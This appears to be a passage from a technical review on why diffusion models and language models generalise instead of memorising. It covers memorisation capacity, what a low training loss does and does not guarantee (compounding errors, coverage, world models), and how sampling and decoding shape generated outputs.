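In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two models on sets of 2,048 CelebA faces with no image in common. For a long stretch of training, the two models generated nearly identical faces when started from the same random noise. Up to that point, they must have learned almost entirely from features the two sets shared rather than from individual photographs. Later the outputs diverged, and each model's faces moved closer to its own training set. Kadkhodaie and others had earlier compared such pairs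 of models, but only at the end of training.

### Learning rate, capacity and architecture

Early stopping is one of several things that keep a network away from the ideal denoiser. Marion and Wu (2026) review several others in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*.

One reason, from earlier work by Wu and others, is the learning rate η. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature s in some direction, each update multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηs. If ηs is greater than 2, every update overshoots and lands further away on the other side, so training can't settle there. The minimum that corresponds to copying is typically very sharp, meaning s is large, so a large enough learning rate prevents training from settling at it. This argument is about where training ends up, whereas in Marion and Wu's experiments the benefit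 of a large learning rate appeared during training.

Bonnaire and colleagues describe a threshold in training set size, which depends on the network and the data. Above it, the network lacks the capacity to represent the ideal denoiser, so it would not copy the training data however long it trained.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* examines how models go from copying training images to generating new ones as the training set grows. Some of the images that a model generates repeatedly, as if it had memorised them, are not in the training set. These "spurious" samples are most common around the transition and become rare as the training set grows further. Wider networks, which can memorise more, need larger training sets to reach the transition.

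The architecture can also rule out copying. Image networks are often convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position. According to Marion and Wu, Kamb and Ganguli argue that this locality and sharing determine what new images a model can produce. To compute the weights in D(x), a network has to compare the whole noisy image with every whole training image. If each part of the output depends only on a nearby patch, the network can't identify which training image the whole came from, and neighbouring patches may be based on different training images. Kadkhodaie and others argue instead that convolutional networks naturally represent images by smooth patterns that adapt to the shapes in them, which also favours a smooth denoiser.

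### How much of the puzzle is solved

Marion and Wu tested these explanations together on CIFAR-10. They varied the training set from 2,048 to 16,384 images, the network from 3 million to 201 million parameters, the number of images per update from 16 to 128, and the learning rate by a factor of 40.

Again, copying began after a time proportional to the size of the training set. Larger networks began copying sooner but also came closer to the real distribution before copying began, so a simple ratio of capacity to data cannot account for both effects. Smaller batches and larger learning rates also improved the best results reached before copying.

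With larger batches, copying began after proportionally fewer updates, so its timing in these experiments depended on the number of passes through the training set. This is hard to reconcile with Bonnaire and colleagues' result for updates that used the entire set. Both could be right if increasing the batch size stops speeding up training beyond some point.

The researchers had expected the generated images to become steadily more like real ones until the model began copying its training data. In a typical run with 2,048 images, the distance between the generated and real distributions instead fell, rose and then fell again. This "double descent" also occurs in other kinds of machine learning, but usually only on test data. Here it appeared whether they compared the output with training images or with test images. For part of the run, the model therefore had a low training loss while its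 images matched the real ones poorly. They checked whether the model was learning to remove different amounts of noise at different times, but found no useful pattern. Similar experiments on ImageNet did not show the effect, so it may be specific to this setting.

The comparison also showed that FID and similar measures don't reveal copying, even when computed against both the training and test images. These images come from the same source, so a set of generated images is about equally far from both sets. This remained true after the model had started copying.

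Marion and Wu conclude that the question of why large diffusion models do not memorise is largely settled, because the training time before copying starts is proportional to the size of the dataset, and nobody trains for that long. They think researchers should now ask what the models learn before then, which is much less clear. Their second point seems right, because the linear law predicts when a model will start copying but doesn't explain why its earlier images are good. Being far from the ideal denoiser is not enough to explain this, since a network with random weights is also far from it and outputs noise.

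Controlled experiments have tested the law only up to tens of thousands of images, so extending it to hundreds of millions is an extrapolation. Large image generators have also sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly, even when their developers reported no overfitting.

Kaiser and Kollmann found that models behave differently on training images than on unseen images well before they start copying the training images. They measured how much worse a network is at removing noise from unseen images than from training images. In existing, high-performing models for CIFAR and ImageNet, this gap was substantial at intermediate noise levels. It grew with longer training and larger networks, and shrank with more data. They also compared the model's predictions of the final image, made partway through generation, with real photographs. As training went on, the predictions became more similar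 to unseen photographs, but their similarity to training photographs increased faster.

A model can also overfit its loss almost completely without copying anything. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* for kernel methods, which approximate very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training. They assume about as many training examples as there are dimensions, d, and find three phases:

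| Training time | Error on the training set | What the model generates |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to d | Moderate | A bell-curve approximation to the data |
| A higher power of d | Almost zero | A bell curve that has lost the data's correlations |
| Longer than any power of d | Almost zero | Training examples |

In the middle phase, the model fits the training set with a narrow correction around each example. In a space with very many dimensions, a path that starts from random noise almost never comes close enough to an example for its correction to matter. The loss measures the denoiser's error near the training examples, but generation mostly uses the denoiser elsewhere. Bonnaire and colleagues saw a milder version of this, in which the model began to copy training examples only some time after the training and test losses had separated.

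Overfitting is harmful in this theory because the model loses correlations it had already learned. The theory also can't explain how real models produce convincing photographs, because under its assumptions a kernel model's samples follow a distribution no more complex than a Gaussian until it starts copying the training data, however varied that data is.

### What a language model can store

Autoregressive language models have the same optimum, but their training differs. They usually train on most of their text only a few times, and the corpus is far larger than their parameters could store.

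*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures this storage in bits, using the fact that a model's loss on a text is also the length of the code needed to compress the text with that model. If a passage takes 300 bits to encode with a good general model and only 200 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 100 bits about that passage.

To find the limit, they trained small GPT-2-type models on random strings. Such strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model could shorten their code only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which amounts to 704 bits. As they added strings, the total stored rose to about 3.6 bits per parameter and stayed there. A model with a million parameters could therefore hold roughly 5,000 strings. Doubling the parameters' precision raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8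 bits per parameter.

The figure depends on the architecture and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same general approach, with random labels, to another family of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. It treats each measurement as the amount stored, not as an upper limit. Morris and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter.

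Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. Recording which of two equally likely words came next takes one bit. The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, at least 400 times smaller than this one, but the larger model's capacity per parameter would have to be hundreds of times higher for it to store its corpus.

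This average does not rule out copying some of the text. If a passage takes three bits per token to store, 28.8 billion bits are enough for nearly ten billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of the training text, but about as much as 100,000 books.

How much a model memorises of a text also depends on how often it is trained on that text. In one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a model that could store about 3.6 million bits had stored only about 2 million after training on eight million random strings, even though their settings imply some 250 passes over each string. They expected the total to keep rising with more passes. Real text is easier to learn than random strings, but a model has much less opportunity to memorise a passage that appears only once or twice in training.

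The same researchers then trained models on web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and checked whether it reproduced the other 32 exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage. As the sets grew, the share they completed fell almost to the rate for passages they had never seen. Anyone with a good knowledge of English could have completed the passages that the models still got right, so these are not evidence of copying.

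The loss on new text fell only once the training set exceeded the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot store every passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

They also tried to tell from the loss alone whether a passage had been in the training set. This was always at least as easy as extracting the text, and it sometimes worked very well even when no passage could be extracted. A formula fitted to small models predicted the success rate reasonably well for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For modern models, with a hundred or more training tokens per parameter, it predicts that the method would do no better than guessing on a typical passage.

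These results apply to typical passages that occur once. A licence text or a famous speech may occur thousands of times in a web corpus, and each occurrence adds to its weight in f and gives the model another chance to learn it. Such repeated texts can take up a good share of the capacity that ordinary passages don't get. Removing duplicates therefore changes how much a model copies.

### Likelihood on unseen data

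People value image generators and chatbots for producing things that are not in the training set. A model that reached the optimum of its stated objective would only copy that set. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) makes use of the difference between this optimum and a useful model. It shifts a trained model's parameters at random in directions that keep the loss low. The shifted models copy less and still generate well.

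A good reply is that the score on the training set only stands in for the real objective, which is the score on new data from the same source. The data distribution p, which produces new examples, gets the best possible score on new data, and the copying model gets the worst. On this view, a network that stops short of the training optimum has come closer to the real objective.

When a language model reads its corpus once, its training objective is almost exactly the expected log-likelihood over the source of the text, rather than over the training sample. Each batch is new to the model when it arrives, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the whole source. On average, then, every update improves the model's log-likelihood on unseen text. Passages that occur repeatedly in the corpus are an exception.

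This description fits less well when training goes over the same images thousands of times. Every update then follows the training loss, and people use unseen images only to decide when to stop or which settings to keep. Those decisions influence the final model, but only by selecting among the models that training produces.

A model can score well on unseen data and still copy its training data. The lookup-table mixture of Theis and colleagues returned near-copies 99% of the time, yet its score fell by at most 6.6 bits per image. That model was contrived, but Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues found a weaker form of the problem in ordinary training in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026).

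Like Favero and colleagues, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained models on separate sets of CelebA faces and compared what the models generated from the same noise. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used 1,024 faces in each set. According to Favero and colleagues, the models' outputs begin to differ when copying begins. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that they began to differ earlier, while the loss on unseen faces was still falling. By the time that loss reached its minimum, when training usually stops, the models produced visibly different faces. Some resembled particular training images, but the standard test for copies found almost none.

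They then repeated the comparison with short sequences from an artificial grammar, for which the ideal denoiser of the source can be computed. They partly scrambled sequences with noise and had the model restore them. At the minimum of the test loss, the model recovered training sequences more often than new ones, while the ideal denoiser showed no such difference. They propose that a network first learns coarse features, which are the same in any sample. It then learns finer features that the sample is too small to determine, and fills them in from individual examples. This still improves its predictions for new data, so the test loss keeps falling.

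The effect doesn't require a neural network. It also appeared in a model that spreads some probability around each training sequence, with one parameter controlling how tightly. At the parameter value with the lowest test loss, the model produced sequences that were closer to the training set than fresh ones from the grammar would be.

More data reduced the bias, which was large with 5,000 sequences and negligible with 70,000. But a collection of any size contains few examples of its rarer subjects, and the same bias may appear there. Kaiser and Kollmann retrained an image model on CIFAR-10 with the images sorted into more and more classes, which left fewer examples in each. The gap between training and unseen images grew with the number of classes. A detailed text prompt has far fewer relevant examples than a class does.

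## What a low loss guarantees about the model

A model's loss on unseen text measures how well it predicts each token from the real text before it, as in training, a setup called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, it continues from its own output instead. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how one mistake can then lead to many more, a problem known as exposure bias.

### How errors add up

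Suppose a task has exactly one correct answer, and after a correct beginning the model picks a wrong token with probability ε. The probability that all L tokens are right is then

(1 − ε)ᴸ

With an error rate of 1% per token, only 13% of 200-token answers are free of errors. The same rate spoiled about 63% of 100-token passages in the earlier example of random tokens. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) find versions of this argument in Yann LeCun's criticism of language models and in older research on imitation learning.

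The arithmetic is correct for this case, and the loss already includes it. The penalty looks tiny only because people quote the loss per token.

The argument fits ordinary text less well. The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every position, but in real text a few tokens are hard to predict and most are easy. It also assumes that no error is recoverable. But an odd adjective rarely ruins a story the way a wrong digit can ruin a calculation, and a model can correct a false step in its next sentence. If the model repaired nine errors in ten, 90% of its 100-token outputs would contain no unrepaired errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a separate program could check the output and go back when something is wrong. The model may have learned a good plan and only failed to carry it out.

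A more general bound needs none of these assumptions. Write δ for the model's excess loss per token, meaning its loss minus the lowest loss any model could have. Take any yes-or-no test that looks at k tokens following a real beginning. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala show that the share of texts the test flags can differ between real and generated text, on average over all positions, by at most

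√(kδ/2)

Here δ, the excess loss per token, is in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). If δ is 0.001, no test on 20 tokens can show a difference of more than ten percentage points. If δ is 0.01 and the test looks at 200 tokens, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound is also hard to apply because nobody knows δ for real text.

### Turning a test into a lower loss

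Cao and Vempala's main theorem avoids this difficulty. It concerns recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory. The kind of test just described is called a distinguisher, and its advantage is the difference between how often it flags generated text and how often it flags real text. A distinguisher might look for unmatched brackets or false sums. Checking text this way is often much easier than writing it.

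Suppose a test flags 20% of the ten-token continuations that a model generates after real beginnings and never flags real text, so its advantage is 0.2. We can improve the model by multiplying the probability of every flagged continuation by e^(−0.2), or 0.82, and rescaling so that the probabilities again total one. Before rescaling, the total is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.964, so rescaling makes every unflagged continuation 3.8% more probable. This includes all real text, so its log-likelihood rises by 0.037 nats for every ten tokens.

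Any test that reliably distinguishes a model's output from real text can be used to lower the model's loss. A test with advantage a can lower it by at least a²/4k nats per token, even if the test sometimes flags real text.

The improved model must still be a network that predicts one token at a time. It goes through every possible continuation of k tokens, computes the old probability and the test result for each, and adds up the ones that begin with a given token. The obvious construction needs two copies of the old network, which doubles its size with each improvement. Cao and Vempala instead save and restore the network's working memory, so one copy can process all the continuations in turn and the size grows much more slowly.

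Comparing the losses of two networks can rule out a successful test without anyone searching for one. Suppose training finds the lowest loss that any network of a certain size can have, and then does the same for a slightly larger size. If some test had an advantage of at least ε against the smaller network, the larger network could include the improvement, which would lower the loss by at least ε²/4k. If the loss falls by less than that, no such test exists.

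The loss can fall by this much only a limited number of times. A network that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, and the loss can't go below zero. With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the required drop is 0.00025 nats, so at most about 43,000 increases in size can produce it. Choosing the starting size at random from a range that spans ten times as many increases gives at least a 90% chance of a network that passes every test within the stated limits.

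The required network size grows in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest test, and doesn't depend on document length. For instance, if the training text contains only correct derivations and a small network can check them, the trained model's derivations of up to k tokens will nearly always be correct too. This is a good formal reason to expect coherent passages from a model trained only to predict the next token.

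### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent may not do. It also uses the average loss over the data distribution rather than over a finite training set, where a model that copies the training examples has the lowest loss. Cao and Vempala leave open how many examples training would need. The proof does not directly apply to transformers, which most current language models are.

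The definition of advantage compares continuations of real beginnings, so the guarantee covers only the first k tokens that a model generates after a real text. The output could still drift later, when the preceding text is itself generated.

The theorem's limit on running time is worse. Each improvement makes the network go through all the continuations again, so the limit is (k × 2ᵏ) raised to a power proportional to k/ε². For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring the constant in that power, this is a number with about 4,000 digits. A network of moderate size could therefore satisfy the theorem and still be too slow to produce even one word.

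For some texts this slowness is probably unavoidable. Cao and Vempala turn Yudkowsky's example, a page that lists numbers before their prime factors, into a proof. If no fast method can factor such numbers, then for long enough numbers the output of any reasonably fast language model will have almost nothing in common with the real documents. (The statistical distance between them is at least 0.99, where 1 means no overlap.)

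A test can still check the factors quickly, by confirming that they are prime and multiplying them. The theorem therefore still implies that a network of moderate size can pass, but that network would have to be extremely slow. A practical model has limited time for each token, so it can't reach a low loss on these documents however well it is trained. This wouldn't be a problem if the factors came first, because the model would then only have to multiply.

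### A path that is easy to find backwards

Factoring is hard to compute, but Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which the right predictions are easy to compute and next-token training still fails to find them. The task uses a graph in which several arms extend from a central node, and each arm is a chain of numbered nodes. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then gives the central node and the last node of one arm. The model must write out that arm's nodes in order, starting from the centre.

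Each step backwards from the end of the path has only one link to follow. But the answer starts at the centre, where several links lead outwards, and the model can choose the right one only if it has already traced the path.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples until they fitted them perfectly: a small transformer, the pre-trained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as they would have by picking an arm at random. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), this happened even on graphs with two arms and five nodes on each path.

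Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing. Once the model sees the first node on the arm, it can find each later node by looking up the link from the node before it. They call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. After the model has learned the shortcut, only the first node still requires it to trace the path. That single token gives little guidance for learning a procedure with many steps, because a procedure with one wrong step does no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model has to find the one right combination among 100,000, with no sign that it is getting closer.

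Their further experiments support this account. When they supplied a wrong first node, the models almost always followed that node's arm to its end, except on graphs with many arms. When the answer ran from the end of the arm to the centre, even models trained from scratch solved the task. They also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the visible part of the answer with dummy tokens so that the model must predict every node from the prompt alone. This worked on some easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not fit the training examples.

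These results don't contradict Cao and Vempala's theorem. The prompt fully determines the answer, so the lowest possible loss is zero, and the models did not reach it on new graphs. But the failure would be hard to see in the average loss per token. With two arms and ten nodes on the path, a model that guesses the arm and looks up the rest has an average loss of 0.1 bits. Given the real preceding tokens, it predicts the next one correctly 95% of the time, yet half the paths it generates are wrong.

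In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) disputes how much this shows about next-token prediction in general. Small transformers still failed in Frydenlund's version of the task, even though every training example was new. They began to succeed when Frydenlund hid some of the visible nodes during training or replaced them with random ones. Keeping the links of each arm in order in the prompt also made the task learnable, although it left the shortcut available.

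Frydenlund concludes that the models lacked easier versions of the problem to learn from. For example, if the first node is hidden, the model must still trace the path back from the end to predict the second, but with one fewer step. These remedies worked only on small graphs, with at most five arms, and became less reliable as the graphs grew.

The failure is therefore real, but it depends on small details of the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that teacher forcing also produces models that write stories with arbitrary conflicts and contrived resolutions, but neither paper tests this. A large, varied corpus probably contains easier versions of many problems, unlike a dataset whose graphs all have the same shape.

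### Planning when many answers are right

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, extended the argument to tasks with many valid answers. In one task, a hidden network links parents to their children, and each training example names two siblings followed by their parent. The model has to produce new examples. Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to writing a pun, where the writer has to choose the punchline before the words that lead up to it.

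The simplest way to generate an example is to choose a parent and then two of its children. But a next-token learner sees the siblings before it predicts the parent, so it can learn to look up the parent from a sibling. It also has to learn which second siblings can follow each first one. With 10 parents and 100 children each, there are 1,000 links between parent and child but about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings, so learning the pairs takes far more data.

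The other tasks were to find triangles in a hidden network and to write lists of links that form a circle or a line when rearranged. No reordering of the tokens would make these tasks easy. The score was the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training set.

Adding teacherless training to the ordinary objective raised the score of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. A text diffusion model of about 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as a transformer of similar size trained to predict the next token. For small transformers, teacherless training helped little or not at all. The next-token models lost points mostly because they reproduced training examples.

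This problem comes from learning from limited data. A model that exactly matched the source of its training examples would always produce valid ones, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. In a preliminary test on news summaries, they found a slight gain in variety, and only for larger models. It is still unknown whether the effect matters for models trained on trillions of tokens.

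### Answers that are too rare to find

People often use a model by drawing many answers and keeping the best one, a method called best-of-N. It works if good answers are at least fairly likely to appear among the N samples. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show that the average loss is a poor guide to this. They define a model's coverage profile as

Cov_N = the probability that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N

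where x is a prompt, y is a response that the data distribution p produces, and q is the model. It is the share of real responses that the model makes at least N times too rare. Despite the name, a low value means good coverage.

Coverage can get worse as the loss improves. Suppose, for example, that 90% of the responses in the data are routine and 10% are ingenious, and only the ingenious ones solve a certain problem. Model A gives every one of these responses a third of its correct probability and puts the remaining probability on nonsense. Model B gives the routine responses exactly their correct probability but gives the ingenious ones a thousandth of theirs.

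| Model | Excess loss per response, in bits | Cov₁₀₀ | Chance of a solution in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.58 | 0 | 97% |
| B | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1% |

Model B has the lower loss but is almost useless for this problem. The loss averages the logarithm of p/q over all responses, whereas coverage measures how often that ratio is very large. Chen and colleagues prove that the failure rate of best-of-N rises and falls with the coverage profile, provided the data contain good answers. Reinforcement learning also seems to need some form of coverage, since it too has to start from answers that the model sometimes produces.

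A low enough loss does guarantee good coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

If the forward KL over whole responses is 1 nat, the model makes at most 17% of responses 1,000 or more times too rare. But KL adds up over the length of a response, so an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token gives a KL of 10 nats for a response of 1,000 tokens. At 10 nats, the bound falls to 10% only for responses that the model makes about 10⁴⁴ or more times too rare.

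Coverage is often far better than this bound suggests. Chen and colleagues illustrate the reason with a model of a single yes-or-no outcome. Suppose "yes" has a true probability of 0.001 and a training set of 500 examples contains no "yes", which happens about 61% of the time. The maximum likelihood model then gives "yes" a probability of zero, so its forward KL is infinite. Yet "yes" is the only response the model fails to cover, so Cov_N is 0.001 however large N is.

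They then prove that maximum likelihood tends to produce good coverage if the family of models contains the data distribution and the training set is large enough for that family. Suppose a model makes 10% of responses at least 1,000 times too rare. Each such response in the training set lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least 6.9 nats relative to the true distribution. The model could offset some of this on other examples, but a wrong distribution rarely outscores the true one by much on data drawn from the true one. The maximum likelihood model scores at least as well as the true distribution on the training set, so it is unlikely to make that many responses so rare.

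For some simple families of models, the resulting bound hardly depends on response length. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage stayed about the same.

The guarantee concerns the model with the highest likelihood, and actual training can behave differently. On the same kind of task, KL fell throughout training, but at some point coverage got worse, and so did the best-of-N success rate. KL and coverage predicted success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. Choosing a saved version of the model by a tournament designed for coverage gave better results than choosing the version with the lowest KL. In a simplified theoretical setting, Chen and colleagues also show that ordinary gradient descent can produce a model with poor coverage on long sequences, and that limiting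 the size of each update fixes this.

The task is artificial, and for web text nobody can calculate either quantity exactly, because both depend on the true probability of each response. But the example needs no special assumptions, so a lower loss can't in general guarantee a better result from repeated sampling.

### Accurate predictions from different mechanisms

The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities. A multiplication table and a method for multiplying give the same answer for every product in the table, so both get the same loss on those products. The difference appears on larger numbers, or when someone adapts the model to a new task. Chen and colleagues cite five papers from 2022 to 2025 in which a better next-token predictor did not reliably become a better model after further training.

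Vafa, Chang and colleagues looked for such differences in a model of planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

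Under Newton's laws, a planet's future depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer based its predictions on these quantities. They trained it further on small sets of examples whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, then examined how it generalised. It often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for nearly identical ones.

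They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. For one set of simulated solar systems, the search instead returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. It returned a different meaningless formula for each of four other sets. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true physical quantities, so the search method did not cause these errors.

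Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a model with a low loss may learn which moves are legal without learning the exact position of the pieces. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on lists of moves, and the networks' preferred next moves were legal at least about 90% of the time. They then trained a network to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but its version frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The training loss had rewarded it for predicting the next move, and many different boards permit the same moves.

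In a simpler game, a piece moves along a line of five positions. All the networks' preferred moves were legal, but the networks differed greatly when Vafa and colleagues gave them new tasks that depended on the piece's position. An older type of recurrent network scored 0.78 and the transformer 0.48 on treating different routes to the same position alike, where 1 is perfect. In Othello, networks that scored better on such measures also learned more easily to answer new questions about the board, such as which colour had more pieces.

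These results show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a reusable model of the world, though not that next-token training prevents one. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) that the failure with the planets came mainly from how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so at the start of training the model's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model and found that its representations only roughly preserved the intervals' order in space. In these representations, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. A model that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate distances, which it needs to calculate gravity.

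They instead used the coordinates directly as numbers, with squared error as the loss. (Squared error is also a negative log-likelihood, up to constants, if the model's predictions are bell curves of fixed width.) At first this made compounding errors worse, because nothing limited how far a predicted position could stray. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed the problem, since the model then learned to continue from slightly wrong positions. With this change, squared error gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size they tried.

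The transformer learned one of two mechanisms, both suited to the same objective, depending on how many earlier positions it was given. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the past orbit and continued along the curve, much as Johannes Kepler described the planets. With only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force, as in Newton's account.

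The reply weakens any general claim that transformers can't learn physical laws from prediction. But its experiments used a much simpler dataset, with a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. Limiting the context also gives the model part of the answer, because over short intervals Newton's laws make the next position depend only on the current position and the one before it. Liu and colleagues regard this assumption as mild and general, but a scientist who did not yet know the law would still have to guess that it applied.

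## How outputs are drawn from the learned distribution

A language model outputs only probabilities, and a sampling procedure, or sampler, turns them into text. The simplest sampler draws at random according to these probabilities, so a chatbot's reply need not be the most probable one under the model. People often assume otherwise because training maximises likelihood. Training does this by adjusting the model to make a fixed set of texts more probable, whereas generation produces a new text without changing the model.

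### Drawing at random

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares one step of plain sampling to throwing a dart at a line. The line is divided into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and the token whose segment the dart hits is added to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the extended text for the next throw. By the chain rule, a text with a probability of one in a million appears once in a million runs on average. Even the most probable text appears only as often as its probability implies.

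When a diffusion model generates an image, the sampler removes some of the noise at each step and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The removal moves the image in the direction of the score, which points towards higher density, and the fresh noise keeps the image from simply climbing to the most probable one. With an exact score and small enough steps, the two effects balance and images appear in proportion to their density. Some samplers add no fresh noise and halve the score term instead, which in theory gives the same distribution.

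### Why the most probable output is unrepresentative

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most probable run is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. This run has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A typical run contains about ten tails, and 97% of runs contain between 4 and 16. Any particular run with ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable than the all-heads run, but there are 17 trillion such runs, and together they have a probability of 13%.

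The entropy of this coin is 0.47 bits per toss, so a run of 100 tosses takes about 47 bits to encode on average. The all-heads run, which is the mode, takes only 15. The typical set, illustrated earlier by the string of As, consists of the runs whose bits per toss are close to the entropy. In long runs, this set has nearly all the probability. The mode lies outside it and contains no tails, so it is a misleading example of how the coin lands.

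The most probable long text is also atypical, because human writing contains an unexpected word every so often and a text made only of the most predictable words has none. This argument is much weaker for short outputs. If a question has a one-word answer and the model gives that word a probability of 95%, the most probable output is also the usual one.

### Searching for the most probable text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the most probable sequence. Suppose a model gives the sequence AB probability 0.4, and BA and BB probability 0.3 each. Greedy decoding starts with B, because the first token is B with probability 0.6, and ends with a sequence of probability 0.3. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial sequences. At each step, it extends each one by every possible token and keeps the most probable results.

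Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact mode of translation models, meaning the single most probable translation of each sentence. A translation's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so their program abandoned any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. When they ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translated into German, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them.

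Beam search, keeping ten partial translations at each step, scored 30.3 on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation. Greedy decoding scored 29.3. Exact search, which always finds the mode (the model's most probable translation), scored 2.1. Beam search missed the mode for 58% of the sentences, which is partly why its translations were good.

An empty translation can be the most probable output, or mode, because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as tokens are added. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.0001 to stopping at once and 0.6 to each of the twenty tokens of a good translation. The good translation then has a probability of about 0.00004, less than half that of the empty one. Plain sampling would still return the empty translation only about once in 10,000 attempts. This effect of length fits the finding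 that the mode was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

Stahlberg and Byrne regard this as a serious failure of the model. A stronger model did better, with an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences. When they ruled out very short translations, the search often returned translations only slightly above the minimum length. Dividing each log-probability by the translation's length gave about the right lengths, but the translations still scored slightly below those from ordinary beam search. They also cite Ott and others' suggestion that noisy training data may contribute to the problem. If one training sentence in 10,000 had a blank translation, even a model that matched its data exactly could have an empty mode.

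In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied open-ended writing by having a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue 5,000 web page openings for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. For each kind of text, the table gives the share of repetitive passages and the perplexity under the model. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

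| Text | Perplexity | Ends in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The model made a phrase more probable each time it appeared, so a loop became harder to leave the longer it went on. Wider beams produced fewer loops, largely because they produced shorter passages. When the beam held 64 or more partial texts, the search usually stopped straight after the opening, much as it did with the translation models.

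Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text isn't the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. That may contribute, but the same gap appears in the coin flips, because any source with enough variety will produce output less predictable than its mode.

### Do recent language models still do this?

The repetition persists in some models much newer than those translation and GPT-2 models, which are about seven years old. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models that write out long chains of reasoning and have up to 32 billion parameters. They used problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Every model sometimes repeated the same long phrase at least twenty times when the sampler strongly favoured the most probable tokens.

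Larger models looped less. A version of the open Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped 76% of the time, compared with 37% for one with 32 billion. With greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model whose answers it had learned from looped in 4%. If the small model had matched the larger one exactly, it would have looped no more often. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the looping to errors in learning as well as to the sampler.

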